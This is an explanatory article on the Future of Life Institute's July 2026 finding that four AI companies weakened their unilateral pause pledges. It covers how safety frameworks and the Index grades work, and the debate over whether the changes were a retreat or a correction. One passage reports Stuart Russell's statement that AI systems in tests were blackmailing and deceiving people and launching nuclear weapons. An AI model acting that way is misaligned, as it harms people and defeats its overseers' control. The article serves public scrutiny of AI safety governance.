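# The July 2026 finding that AI companies weakened their own safety commitments

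## What the study reported and what the companies had promised

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a report card, made up mostly of letter grades, on the safety practices of nine companies that build advanced AI systems. The institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes a new edition about every six months, and the Summer 2026 edition appeared on 7 July. Several of the companies had earlier pledged to stop developing or releasing a model if it became dangerous before adequate protections were ready. FLI's reviewers concluded that four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had since weakened or dropped that pledge.

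FLI says the four companies "have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if redlines are approached", some of them citing conditions that depend on competitors. A redline is a danger limit that a company has set in advance, and pausing unilaterally means stopping regardless of what rivals do. The finding therefore covers only one kind of promise at four companies. In the same list of key findings, FLI credits those four and xAI with publishing fuller safety documents as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, but says the documents have "weak teeth".

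In the summary, FLI also writes that "reviewers" argued the shift has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the detailed chapter, it attributes that remark to one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic, and again cites "one reviewer" for the points about the other three companies.

In its two-page summary, FLI also criticises the companies for retreating "despite calling publicly for a pause". Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced development within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had also spoken in favour. No company offered to go first, and FLI points out that each of these calls depends on other well-resourced companies, in China as well as the United States, stopping at the same time on terms that outsiders can verify.

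### From the finding to the headline

Public radio gave the news a different slant. The programme *Here & Now* ran an interview about the Index under the headline *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (WBUR, 2026), and other stations, including WFAE (2026) in Charlotte, posted the same short item under the same title. The headline implies that self-policing caused the weakening, so readers will suppose that FLI had studied what happens when companies enforce their own rules and had found that the rules weaken.

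FLI's reviewers graded evidence about nine companies, gathered up to 3 June 2026, but did not examine whether self-policing caused the weakening. To show that it did, someone would have to compare companies that police themselves with companies under binding rules, or follow the same company before and after a law took effect. Without such evidence, self-policing is one of several possible causes, along with competition and a change of mind about what a pause by one company would achieve. The companies were also not working entirely without outside rules. FLI's grading sheets compare their documents with a European code of practice and state laws from California, New York and Illinois, some already in force and some on the way.

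The headline reflects the review panel's opinion, given in FLI's conclusion, that the credibility of safety at the most advanced companies "can no longer rest on self-governance" and that outsiders must verify it. FLI had reached this recommendation well before this edition. When the Summer 2025 edition came out, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told the press that self-regulation "simply isn't working", as quoted by Hardin (2025) in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*.

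Press coverage also made the finding broader. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the main press report, published by Axios, said the four companies had weakened or eliminated commitments "to pause development", omitting the word "unilaterally". Later, in a radio interview with Axios's chief technology correspondent, Ina Fried, WBUR described the companies as "quietly" backing away from "some safety protocols". Neither phrase is in FLI's finding. Whether the changes were quiet depends on what each company told the public when it revised its document.

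Axios's own summary is more accurate than the headline. Axios wrote that the voluntary system has begun eroding before governments have put a durable alternative in place, which gives the order of events without claiming a cause. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, went much further in a comment on FLI's web page for the Index, saying companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Russell was describing intentions, but the finding is about the text of pledges, and a company can loosen a pledge without planning to use the added freedom.

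### The organisation behind the Index

FLI was founded in 2014 and had early support from Elon Musk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In a press release for the previous edition, it called itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, with a staff of more than 35 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It is also openly an advocate. "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff," Tegmark said on the day the study came out. Axios cautioned that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its worries.

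The design of the Index also reflects this advocacy. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. FLI describes the purpose of the Index as "reputational pressure", meaning that companies that see themselves ranked against their rivals may try to improve their position. Tegmark told Axios that this was already happening inside the companies, citing as evidence that more than half of them had answered FLI's questionnaire.

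Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the Index penalises developers who publish their models for anyone to download and modify. The company argued that its customers can build in whatever controls they need, and that letting a few firms decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else is itself dangerous. This objection applies to Mistral's grade but has little bearing on the finding about pause pledges, which concerns documents that four other companies wrote and published themselves. Anyone can compare the old and new versions, so FLI's leanings matter less for that finding than for the grades, though they may well influence the choice of words such as "voided".

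### How a safety framework works

The documents in question are safety frameworks, in which companies publish how they will judge whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, and what they will do if it is. Companies use other names for them, and the details differ a good deal, but most follow a common pattern. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023 and catalogued the resulting frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

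To illustrate the pattern, suppose an invented company, Alder, states in its framework that a model needs special protection once it can guide a person with a basic science degree through making a known biological weapon. This is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the framework requires the company to do more. Alder chose it by starting from a disaster and working backwards to what a model would have to be able to do to bring it about.

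Alder's staff and some outside biologists then test the model while it is still in training, trying to draw out all the information it can provide. They use a version that does not refuse questions, because refusals could make a dangerous model look harmless. Volunteers with the model's help produce a workable plan, while volunteers with only a search engine do not, so the model has crossed the threshold.

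The framework now calls for safeguards, and Alder has named two: filters that block dangerous requests, and computer security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the files of numbers that make it work. A thief who has the weights can run the model without any filters. The security is in place, but the filters aren't ready. Testers find a way around them in an afternoon, and the engineers want three more months.

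What happens next depends on the consequence Alder wrote down beforehand. If it made a pause pledge, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model that lacks required safeguards, it must delay the model's release for three months. If the pledge also covers development, Alder may have to stop training too. Meanwhile, a rival is about to launch a similar product. Such a pledge is much harder to keep once it applies than to make while the threshold is far off.

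Under a unilateral pledge, Alder waits regardless of what its rival does. A conditional pledge binds a company only while its rivals behave in a certain way. It might let Alder relax its requirements if a competitor has already released a comparable model without equal safeguards. The usual argument for such a clause is based on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. If anyone can already get an explanation of the same pathogen from the competitor's model, Alder can say that its own model adds little risk, though the total risk may be as high as before.

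Real companies' thresholds are much like Alder's. METR quotes a version of Anthropic's framework that sets a threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has two levels. At "High", a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and the company must have safeguards working before release. At "Critical", a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI measures the help at the High level against the tools available in 2021, so the threshold does not rise as everyone's models improve.

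Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine had capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all three.

### The promises, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026). Each company wrote its own rules, ran its own tests and kept the right to revise the rules.

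In May 2024, at an international summit on AI in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, describes the commitments as promises to the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea and to the public. The companies agreed to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable unless adequately reduced, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and to say who inside the company would be accountable for doing so. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, they committed, in FLI's summary, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

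That is a pledge to pause, and FLI's summary of it mentions no exception for what competitors do. It is the closest thing the industry has to a common promise, and a useful baseline for judging the later changes. But the signatories choose their own thresholds, and they may define them by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. A company that moves its threshold can therefore keep the Seoul promise and still release a model it would once have held back.

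Companies followed through unevenly, and in February 2025 The Midas Project reported that they had fallen short of what they signed. Meta and xAI published frameworks during 2025, and by that December METR counted twelve, some from companies better known for other products, such as Amazon and the chipmaker NVIDIA. By then publication was becoming less voluntary, since California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Even so, in October 2026, three months after the radio headline, the White House and several leading companies released a new voluntary pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but noted that it leaves other questions unanswered.

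Four of the nine companies in the Index (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) had no published framework. The three Chinese companies among them had signed safety commitments from a research institute under China's industry ministry, and Mistral had signed the Seoul text. FLI's reviewers gave them a little credit for this, though one dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Only the five companies that had published a framework could be accused of backsliding on it, and four of them were. The fifth, xAI, had promised less to begin with. METR found conditions for halting a release in xAI's framework but none for halting development.

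The versions FLI reviewed also differ in age. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all issued new ones between METR's comparison and the Index. OpenAI's had been in place since April 2025, so it dropped any commitments more than a year before the headlines. METR found conditions for halting both release and development in that same version, which suggests that "weakened" fits OpenAI's case better than "voided". Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, dated March 2026, which defines large-scale harm much as the new state laws do. FLI also lists Meta's earlier Frontier AI Framework (version 1.1, July 2025) next to its newer one.

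| Company | Safety framework | Version in force on 3 June 2026 | Date of that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2 | 7 April 2026 |

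## How the study was made and how much its method can show

The Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in early June 2026 and immediately sent it to seven outside experts to grade. Its full report, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reproduces the material the experts received, so readers can trace most of the steps from evidence to grade.

### From evidence to grades

FLI mainly wants to cover the developers of the most capable models. Its staff started from the 11 April rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and also considered which companies were still investing in new systems. FLI also requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, the only European company of the nine, was not in the previous edition. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its research.

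The staff then gathered facts about each company under 37 headings, which FLI calls indicators. One indicator covers whether independent experts can test a model before its release, for example, and another whether the company marks AI-generated content so that people can recognise it. The indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk Assessment: tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders (6 indicators)
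- Current Harms: safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use (9)
- Safety Frameworks: the published frameworks themselves (4)
- Existential Safety: plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability (4)
- Governance and Accountability: company structure and protection for whistleblowers (4)
- Information Sharing: openness about products and risks, and the company's stance on regulation (10)

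Thirty-five of the indicators come from the previous edition. FLI added the two on serious incidents and military use.

Most of the evidence is public: company policies, technical reports on models, research papers, benchmark results and press investigations. To fill gaps, FLI emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April. Nearly half the questions were about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Taking part is one of the indicators, so a company that ignores the survey loses credit on that indicator and misses the chance to report information it has not published.

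Four of the seven reviewers are computer scientists at North American universities: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li and Tegan Maharaj. Robert Trager directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, Yi Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. All seven received all the evidence, but each graded only the domains FLI assigned them based on their expertise.

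Each reviewer gives each company one letter grade per domain and decides how much each indicator should count. FLI averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores into an overall score. Each domain, including Safety Frameworks, therefore makes up a sixth of a company's overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten.

This leaves a lot to judgement. Two reviewers can agree on every fact about a company and still grade it differently if one cares most about testing by outsiders and the other about the company's own tests. FLI acknowledges a tension between giving experts this freedom and keeping grades consistent. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C came from a panel that agreed on a C or from one split evenly between A and F.

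### One grade worked through

To calculate the averages, FLI converts letter grades to numbers on the scale that American universities use. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. Each plus adds 0.3 and each minus subtracts 0.3.

OpenAI got a C+ in Risk Assessment and in Safety Frameworks (2.3 each), a C in Current Harms and in Governance and Accountability (2.0 each), a D+ in Existential Safety (1.3), and a B- in Information Sharing (2.7). These six scores average 2.10, but FLI reports OpenAI's overall score as 2.28.

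The likely explanation is that FLI averages the exact domain scores, which it does not print beside the letters, and rounds each one down to a letter grade. A domain score of 2.6 would then appear as a C+, because a B- requires 2.7. If so, each letter gives only the lowest possible score for that domain. OpenAI's six exact scores would total at least 12.6 but less than 14.7, which is the total if every letter were one step higher. Its overall score would lie between 2.10 and 2.45, and 2.28 is almost exactly in the middle.

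The overall letter grades fit the same rule. Anthropic's 2.66 is 0.04 short of a B-, so FLI gives it a C+. xAI's 0.65 is much closer to a D- than to an F, but it gets an F. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so it gets a C in FLI's table of results. FLI calls the same score a C+ in the text beneath the chapter heading, apparently by mistake.

| Company | Overall score, Winter 2025 | Overall score, Summer 2026 | Overall grade, Summer 2026 | Safety Frameworks, Winter 2025 | Safety Frameworks, Summer 2026 |
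|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not included | 0.33 | F | not included | F |

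### What changed since the previous edition

FLI published the first Index in late 2024, covering six companies, and the Summer 2026 edition is the fourth. The early editions are hard to compare with the latest. The Summer 2025 Index, for instance, included framework grades from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, as Hardin mentions in FLI's press release. FLI still uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, but its own panel now does all the grading.

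The new edition is best compared with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), with which it shares 35 indicators and six reviewers. The leading companies' scores fell only slightly between the two editions, by 0.01 for Anthropic, 0.03 for OpenAI and 0.07 for Google DeepMind.

These changes are small. If all seven reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers a company from B- to C+, a drop of 0.4, the company's domain score falls by about 0.06 and its overall score by just under 0.01. That alone could account for Anthropic's whole decline. Two of the winter reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, had since left the panel and Trager had joined, which could easily produce differences of this size even if the companies had done nothing new.

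The letter grades exaggerate OpenAI's decline. Its score fell by only 0.03, but that took it below 2.3, so its grade dropped from C+ to C and FLI marked it with a downward arrow. Anthropic kept its C+, although the change in its score differed from OpenAI's by only 0.02.

Anthropic's steady total also combines gains and losses. The company's grades rose one step in four domains but fell two steps in Risk Assessment, from B to C+, and one step in Information Sharing.

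The changes are larger lower in the table. xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point, and Meta gained 0.22. Meta answered the survey this time and xAI didn't, the reverse of the winter edition. That probably affected their Information Sharing grades, though Meta had also published a more detailed framework and run more tests.

Companies sometimes act on the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) advice between editions of its index. In the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), FLI urged Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. Anthropic had promised to do so by the winter and had published the policy by the following summer. FLI hopes to have this effect, although Anthropic may have had other reasons.

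The Safety Frameworks grades are more surprising. In the edition that reported the retreat from pause pledges, FLI raised Anthropic's grade in this domain from C+ to B- and Meta's from D+ to C-. OpenAI stayed at C+. Of the four companies in the finding, only Google DeepMind fell, from C+ in the winter to C.

The grading scale explains much of this. FLI tells reviewers that an F means no credible framework, a C means a basic one without clear thresholds or governance details, and an A means a comprehensive one with strong accountability. The scale doesn't cover whether a company has kept its earlier promises. Alder, the invented company from the previous section, could add a chapter on cyberattacks, put a named executive in charge and hire an outside reviewer, while changing "must pause" to "may pause". A panellist who followed the scale could reasonably raise its grade.

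Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic. Reviewers praised its framework as the most detailed, and FLI's staff welcomed a new commitment to have outsiders check about once a year whether the company had followed its own procedures. Reviewers praised Meta's framework for its analysis of how disasters might happen. The better grades therefore do not refute the finding about pause pledges. A framework can lose a firm promise and still score higher, so the grades are a poor guide to whether companies are keeping their promises.

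### Objections to the grades

FLI acknowledges that it relies on public documents. Companies control what they disclose, so a low grade may mean poor safety or only poor disclosure. FLI cannot check companies' claims independently and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Outsiders can learn almost nothing about some important matters, such as how much a company spends on protecting its model weights from theft, so FLI looks instead at how the company assesses security risks. Safety culture is similarly hard to document. FLI also says its benchmarks and incident records probably understate current harm, because they miss effects on education, people's independence of thought and the environment, among other things.

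eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* draws the practical lesson for businesses choosing an AI supplier. The grades are averages of expert opinion and no substitute for an audit of working systems, and a company can do well on disclosure without its model being any harder to attack. This weakness matters less for the finding about pause pledges, which concerns public texts, though FLI would need inside access to learn whether managers ever intended to keep the promise, or whether they would still pause without one.

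Mistral's objection that the Index penalises companies for publishing their models has some basis. One indicator in the Current Harms domain covers preventing customers from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). A company that lets anyone download its model can do little to prevent this. The benchmarks in the same domain test the company's own model, so they leave out any controls that a customer adds later. In the winter edition, FLI had also advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing model weights. Companies get no credit under any indicator for the outside scrutiny that Mistral told Axios open models make possible.

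But this accounts for only part of Mistral's result. It got an F in Current Harms, where the best grade was Anthropic's B-. If Mistral had matched that, its overall score would have risen from 0.33 to about 0.8 at most, which is still a D-. It would have passed DeepSeek and possibly xAI, but no one else. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also publish models for download, and both got a C- in Current Harms. Mistral's grades in other domains were low in good part because it did not do things that an open developer easily could. It has published no safety framework or whistleblowing policy, and it did not answer the survey.

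The Chinese companies could make a similar complaint. FLI rewards voluntary commitments and public disclosure, which Hardin conceded are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, where companies already work under government rules. FLI now gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain, but lets them decide how much allowance to make.

The objection most relevant to the pause pledges concerns the panel. Several reviewers share serious concerns about advanced AI, as Axios pointed out, and they say so openly. On FLI's web page for the Index, Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". FLI says it chose people with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, but strong views about a subject don't usually count as a conflict of interest. FLI accepts that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

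People who study the dangers of AI are likely to be worried about them, but a panel of sceptics would have its own leanings. A strict panel tends to lower every company's grade, which affects the ranking less than the grades themselves. The finding that Anthropic ranked above Google DeepMind is therefore more reliable than the finding that no company scored above a C+.

This defence is weaker for pause pledges. Reviewers who believe that companies may soon have to pause will see a promise to do so as central to a framework, and its removal as a disaster. Someone who thinks a pause by one company would achieve nothing could find the same edit minor, or even sensible. A more neutral grading system would not settle this disagreement.

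### What the pause finding rests on

None of the 37 indicators counts changes between versions of a framework. The four in the Safety Frameworks domain cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. In the evidence for that domain, FLI's staff describe almost only the versions then in force, occasionally noting that something is new.

The comparison of old and new pause clauses is in the evidence for a different domain, Existential Safety. Under the heading of company strategy, the staff quote or summarise the earlier and later wording for all four companies and link to most of the original documents. Every reviewer received this material, including any who did not grade Existential Safety, so they all had evidence of the changes and could look up the sources.

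FLI's staff also gave reviewers their own interpretation of the changes. They wrote that Anthropic had "abandoned" its commitment in favour of "weaker" conditions, and that Meta had replaced the only "hard halt" in its earlier framework. They included Anthropic's reason for the change, which was that the danger depends on what several developers do. But reviewers read FLI's verdict before giving their own, so when they described the changes as a retreat, they were partly agreeing with FLI's description.

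It is unclear how many of the panel agreed with the criticism. Comments were optional, and FLI publishes them without names, so the "one reviewer" it cites on Anthropic could be the same person as the "one reviewer" it cites on the other three companies. The rest of the panel may have agreed without commenting, or some may have thought the changes reasonable. FLI nevertheless calls the criticism "the panel's assessment" in its conclusion. Only Russell has made a similar criticism under his own name, in his comment on the web page.

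FLI's recommendations are also narrower than its finding. FLI tells Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments" and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding", but doesn't tell OpenAI or Meta to do the same. It asks OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the company's internal safety advisers, and Meta to set up audits of its framework. FLI does not explain the difference. It may have wanted to keep each list short or considered other problems at those two companies more urgent.

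Measuring backsliding would require a systematic count of the kind a later section describes. Researchers would match every commitment in the old version of a framework to its counterpart in the new one and record whether it had become stronger, become weaker or disappeared. Ideally, two people would do this separately and compare their results. Researchers could then tell whether the pause clauses were typical of the revisions or an exception. FLI instead picked out one kind of clause. That choice is defensible, since a promise to stop matters more than most of the text around it, but it cannot support a claim about the frameworks as a whole.

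The Index is good evidence that the four companies changed what they say about pausing, and that some well-qualified critics consider the changes serious. The grades add almost nothing to this, since the leaders' totals stayed level and two of the four companies improved in the most relevant domain. Nor can average grades show whether the companies gave up a promise they should have kept or corrected one that made little sense. That depends on the companies' reasons and the exact wording.

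## Two readings of the changes: retreat or correction

Both sides agree that the wording changed, but they disagree about whether the companies gave up a sound promise when it was about to require a sacrifice or replaced a badly designed promise with something more useful.

Most of the debate concerns Anthropic, which rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and explained the changes at length. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea for such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewrite. He defended it in a long personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), on the day the new policy came out.

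### The case for retreat

Both sides borrow an image from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He knows he will want to get loose, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to free him however much he begs. A pause pledge works in the same way. It matters only when it becomes hard to keep, which is also when managers will think of the best reasons for an exception. If a company loosens the pledge as that moment approaches, it has bound itself only for the period when the pledge was easy to keep.

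The timing at Anthropic fits this account, because the company's leaders thought the pledge might soon become very hard to keep. According to Karnofsky, they saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross the next thresholds, for weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much.

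In its conclusion, the Future of Life Institute reports that its reviewers found the weakened pledges more troubling than anything else in the Index. The reviewers want companies to treat the promise to pause as "a genuine and unilateral red line", whatever competitors do. They fear the loosening will spread in what the institute calls a race to the bottom, since each company that relaxes its rules because of its rivals gives those rivals a reason to relax theirs.

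Stuart Russell wrote on FLI's web page that the companies have backed away from their promise to release new systems only with safety measures suited to the systems' abilities. At a UN conference the day before FLI published the Index, Russell said that in tests AI systems were blackmailing, deceiving and launching nuclear weapons, and called these results "big, flashing red warning lights and fire alarms", Axios reported. Anyone who interprets the tests that way will expect to need a pause pledge soon. Karnofsky does not think today's systems pose a high risk of catastrophe, which partly explains why the two see the same change so differently.

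Company heads have begun to talk about coordinating a pause, which David Krueger welcomes in his comment on FLI's page. But he complains that they still aren't telling people how urgent the risk is or how unprepared they are. He does not mention the pledges.

Other critics say people relied on the promise. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one commenter recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said the policy tied the company to the mast. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what. In his essay he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it would pause unilaterally. This is a significant concession,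 because it means critics had some basis for taking the pledge at face value.

### A prediction from 2024

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026).

Their reasoning starts with the cost of the computing power needed to train a leading model, which only large technology companies and very rich investors can pay. These backers want a return. If they suspect a company might shelve a finished model on principle, they can give their money and chips to a less scrupulous rival, or build a model themselves. Even a company founded to be careful therefore has to act like one that maximises profit, or it will lose the means to compete.

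Hermle and Leicht's main example was OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, nearly took most of OpenAI's staff and computing within hours, and Altman returned. They argued that if a board with the formal power to dismiss the chief executive could not enforce its decision, a policy document was unlikely to constrain the company. They also pointed out that no outsider could enforce these policies, and that Meta, which had not published one at the time, did not seem to have suffered for it.

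The prediction holds up well for the pause pledge but less well for the rest of Anthropic's policy. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and it kept them despite the inconvenience. Karnofsky describes work across many departments, complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and negotiations over exemptions. Companies keep some burdensome voluntary promises, partly because breaking them looks bad to staff and customers, and partly because teams and routines form around them. Hermle and Leicht's argument works best for promises that threaten the business, such as a promise to pause.

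The timing also doesn't prove that Anthropic retreated. A company may discover that a rule is unworkable only when it starts preparing to follow it, so an honest correction would also tend to come shortly before the rule took effect. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the new version in February 2025, a year before it appeared. This makes a last-minute panic unlikely, although companies can also plan a retreat well in advance.

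### What Anthropic says went wrong

Anthropic (2026) presents the new version as the result of two and a half years of experience. The original policy had a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. The company hoped these levels would lead its own staff to prepare safeguards and rivals to adopt similar policies. It also expected the thresholds to serve as public warnings. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon from start to finish, for instance, Anthropic would protect its own model and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic knew it probably couldn't meet the highest levels alone, but hoped governments would be helping by the time those levels applied.

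Some of this worked. Anthropic developed better filters to meet its third level, ASL-3, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. But there was never really a public alarm. Models came close to thresholds, but no one could say for certain whether they had crossed them. Meanwhile, governments turned their attention to competitiveness and economic growth.

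The safeguards for later levels also began to look unattainable. Anthropic cites RAND, a research organisation, which says the security a company would need to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have kept its old structure by defining the later levels so loosely that they were easy to meet. It decided that this would go against the purpose of the policy, and changed the rules openly.

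Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave *TIME* a simpler reason, saying it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) quotes the remark.

Kaplan emphasizes competitors, and Anthropic's announcement adds the political climate. Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were already known and the revision was mainly meant to fix design flaws. All three explanations may be right, but they imply different things about the original pledge. If competition was the main reason, the pledge may have been sensible in 2023 and become less so as competition intensified. If the design was at fault, as Karnofsky believes, a unilateral pledge was never a good idea, and Anthropic let people rely on it for more than two years.

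The other three companies are harder to defend in this way. FLI passed Anthropic's explanation on to its reviewers, but for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta it offers only the reviewers' account of what changed. The obvious defence of OpenAI's clause about competitors is the argument from marginal risk. According to Semafor, Google DeepMind's chief executive has suggested, as Anthropic's has, that no company can slow down alone without regulators. But this general view about pausing does not explain particular edits to Google DeepMind's framework.

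Anthropic's reasons do not necessarily apply to companies that have not given them. Karnofsky makes a similar distinction, writing that if a company cares little about risk and made its pledge only to look good, the pledge probably had almost no effect and the company would have dropped it as soon as it mattered. The changes could therefore be a correction at one company and a retreat at another.

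### Could anyone tell when a threshold had been crossed?

Karnofsky's argument about measurement depends on what he calls the "grey zone", in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but can't show that it is high either. Anthropic entered this zone in 2025. Its models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a good case that they were harmless, and it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards. More than nine months later, despite considerable effort, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic adds that such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results arrive.

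METR's original proposal, which Karnofsky helped develop, assumed that evidence of danger would be clearer than it has been. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk, but late enough for their warnings to persuade governments.

FLI proposes making the thresholds measurable and tying them to levels of risk. This would make it harder for a company to explain away a bad result. But someone still has to know which test score corresponds to a real danger, and Anthropic says nobody knows this.

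Anthropic's own behaviour in 2025 suggests a better reply. It added safeguards because it couldn't rule out danger, without waiting for proof. A company could apply the same principle to pausing. Karnofsky objects that Anthropic could manage the burden of the filters, while a pause of several years on ambiguous evidence could cripple it and would look to most people like raising a false alarm. The measurement problem therefore defeats the pledge only if a pause by one company would also achieve too little to justify the harm to that company.

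### Did the pledge make risk assessments less honest?

Anthropic's old policy required the company to slow down or stop if its staff found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky says this put enormous pressure on them to conclude that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not believe they made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself. He argues that without an automatic penalty, the company can describe the risk more frankly.

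An employee who admits to pressure on his own company's safety judgements deserves to be taken seriously, but his admission can also support the opposite conclusion. Gallagher, whose article draws on The Midas Project's monitoring of the companies, sees such pressure as the predictable result of letting companies write their own rules and judge whether they have followed them. Gallagher notes that in accounting, an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. If the penalty attached to a finding tempts a company to ignore a problem, someone else could make the finding and the penalty could stay in place.

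Removing the penalty has probably made it easier for Anthropic to be candid about its models' dangers, but the company still has other reasons not to be. A delayed launch costs money whether or not a policy requires the delay, and a company that publicly admits its model is dangerous may face lawsuits, new regulation or nervous customers.

### Would a lone pause do any good?

Many people think of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off holding back together but each is tempted to go ahead. If they are right, a company that publicly drops its promise to hold back damages the trust that a joint pause would need. Karnofsky rejects the comparison. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, whatever anyone had promised. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, a company that paused alone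 would look deluded and would probably make it easier for competitors to raise money and recruit.

He also thinks companies have more influence when they are ahead, because a proposal to call off the race is most credible from the leader, and a company that has already dropped out has little to offer. He does not rule out a unilateral pause, and has written a private document about when one might be right. But he doubts that anyone can write a reliable rule in advance, because the decision depends on the politics of the moment and on who would find the evidence convincing.

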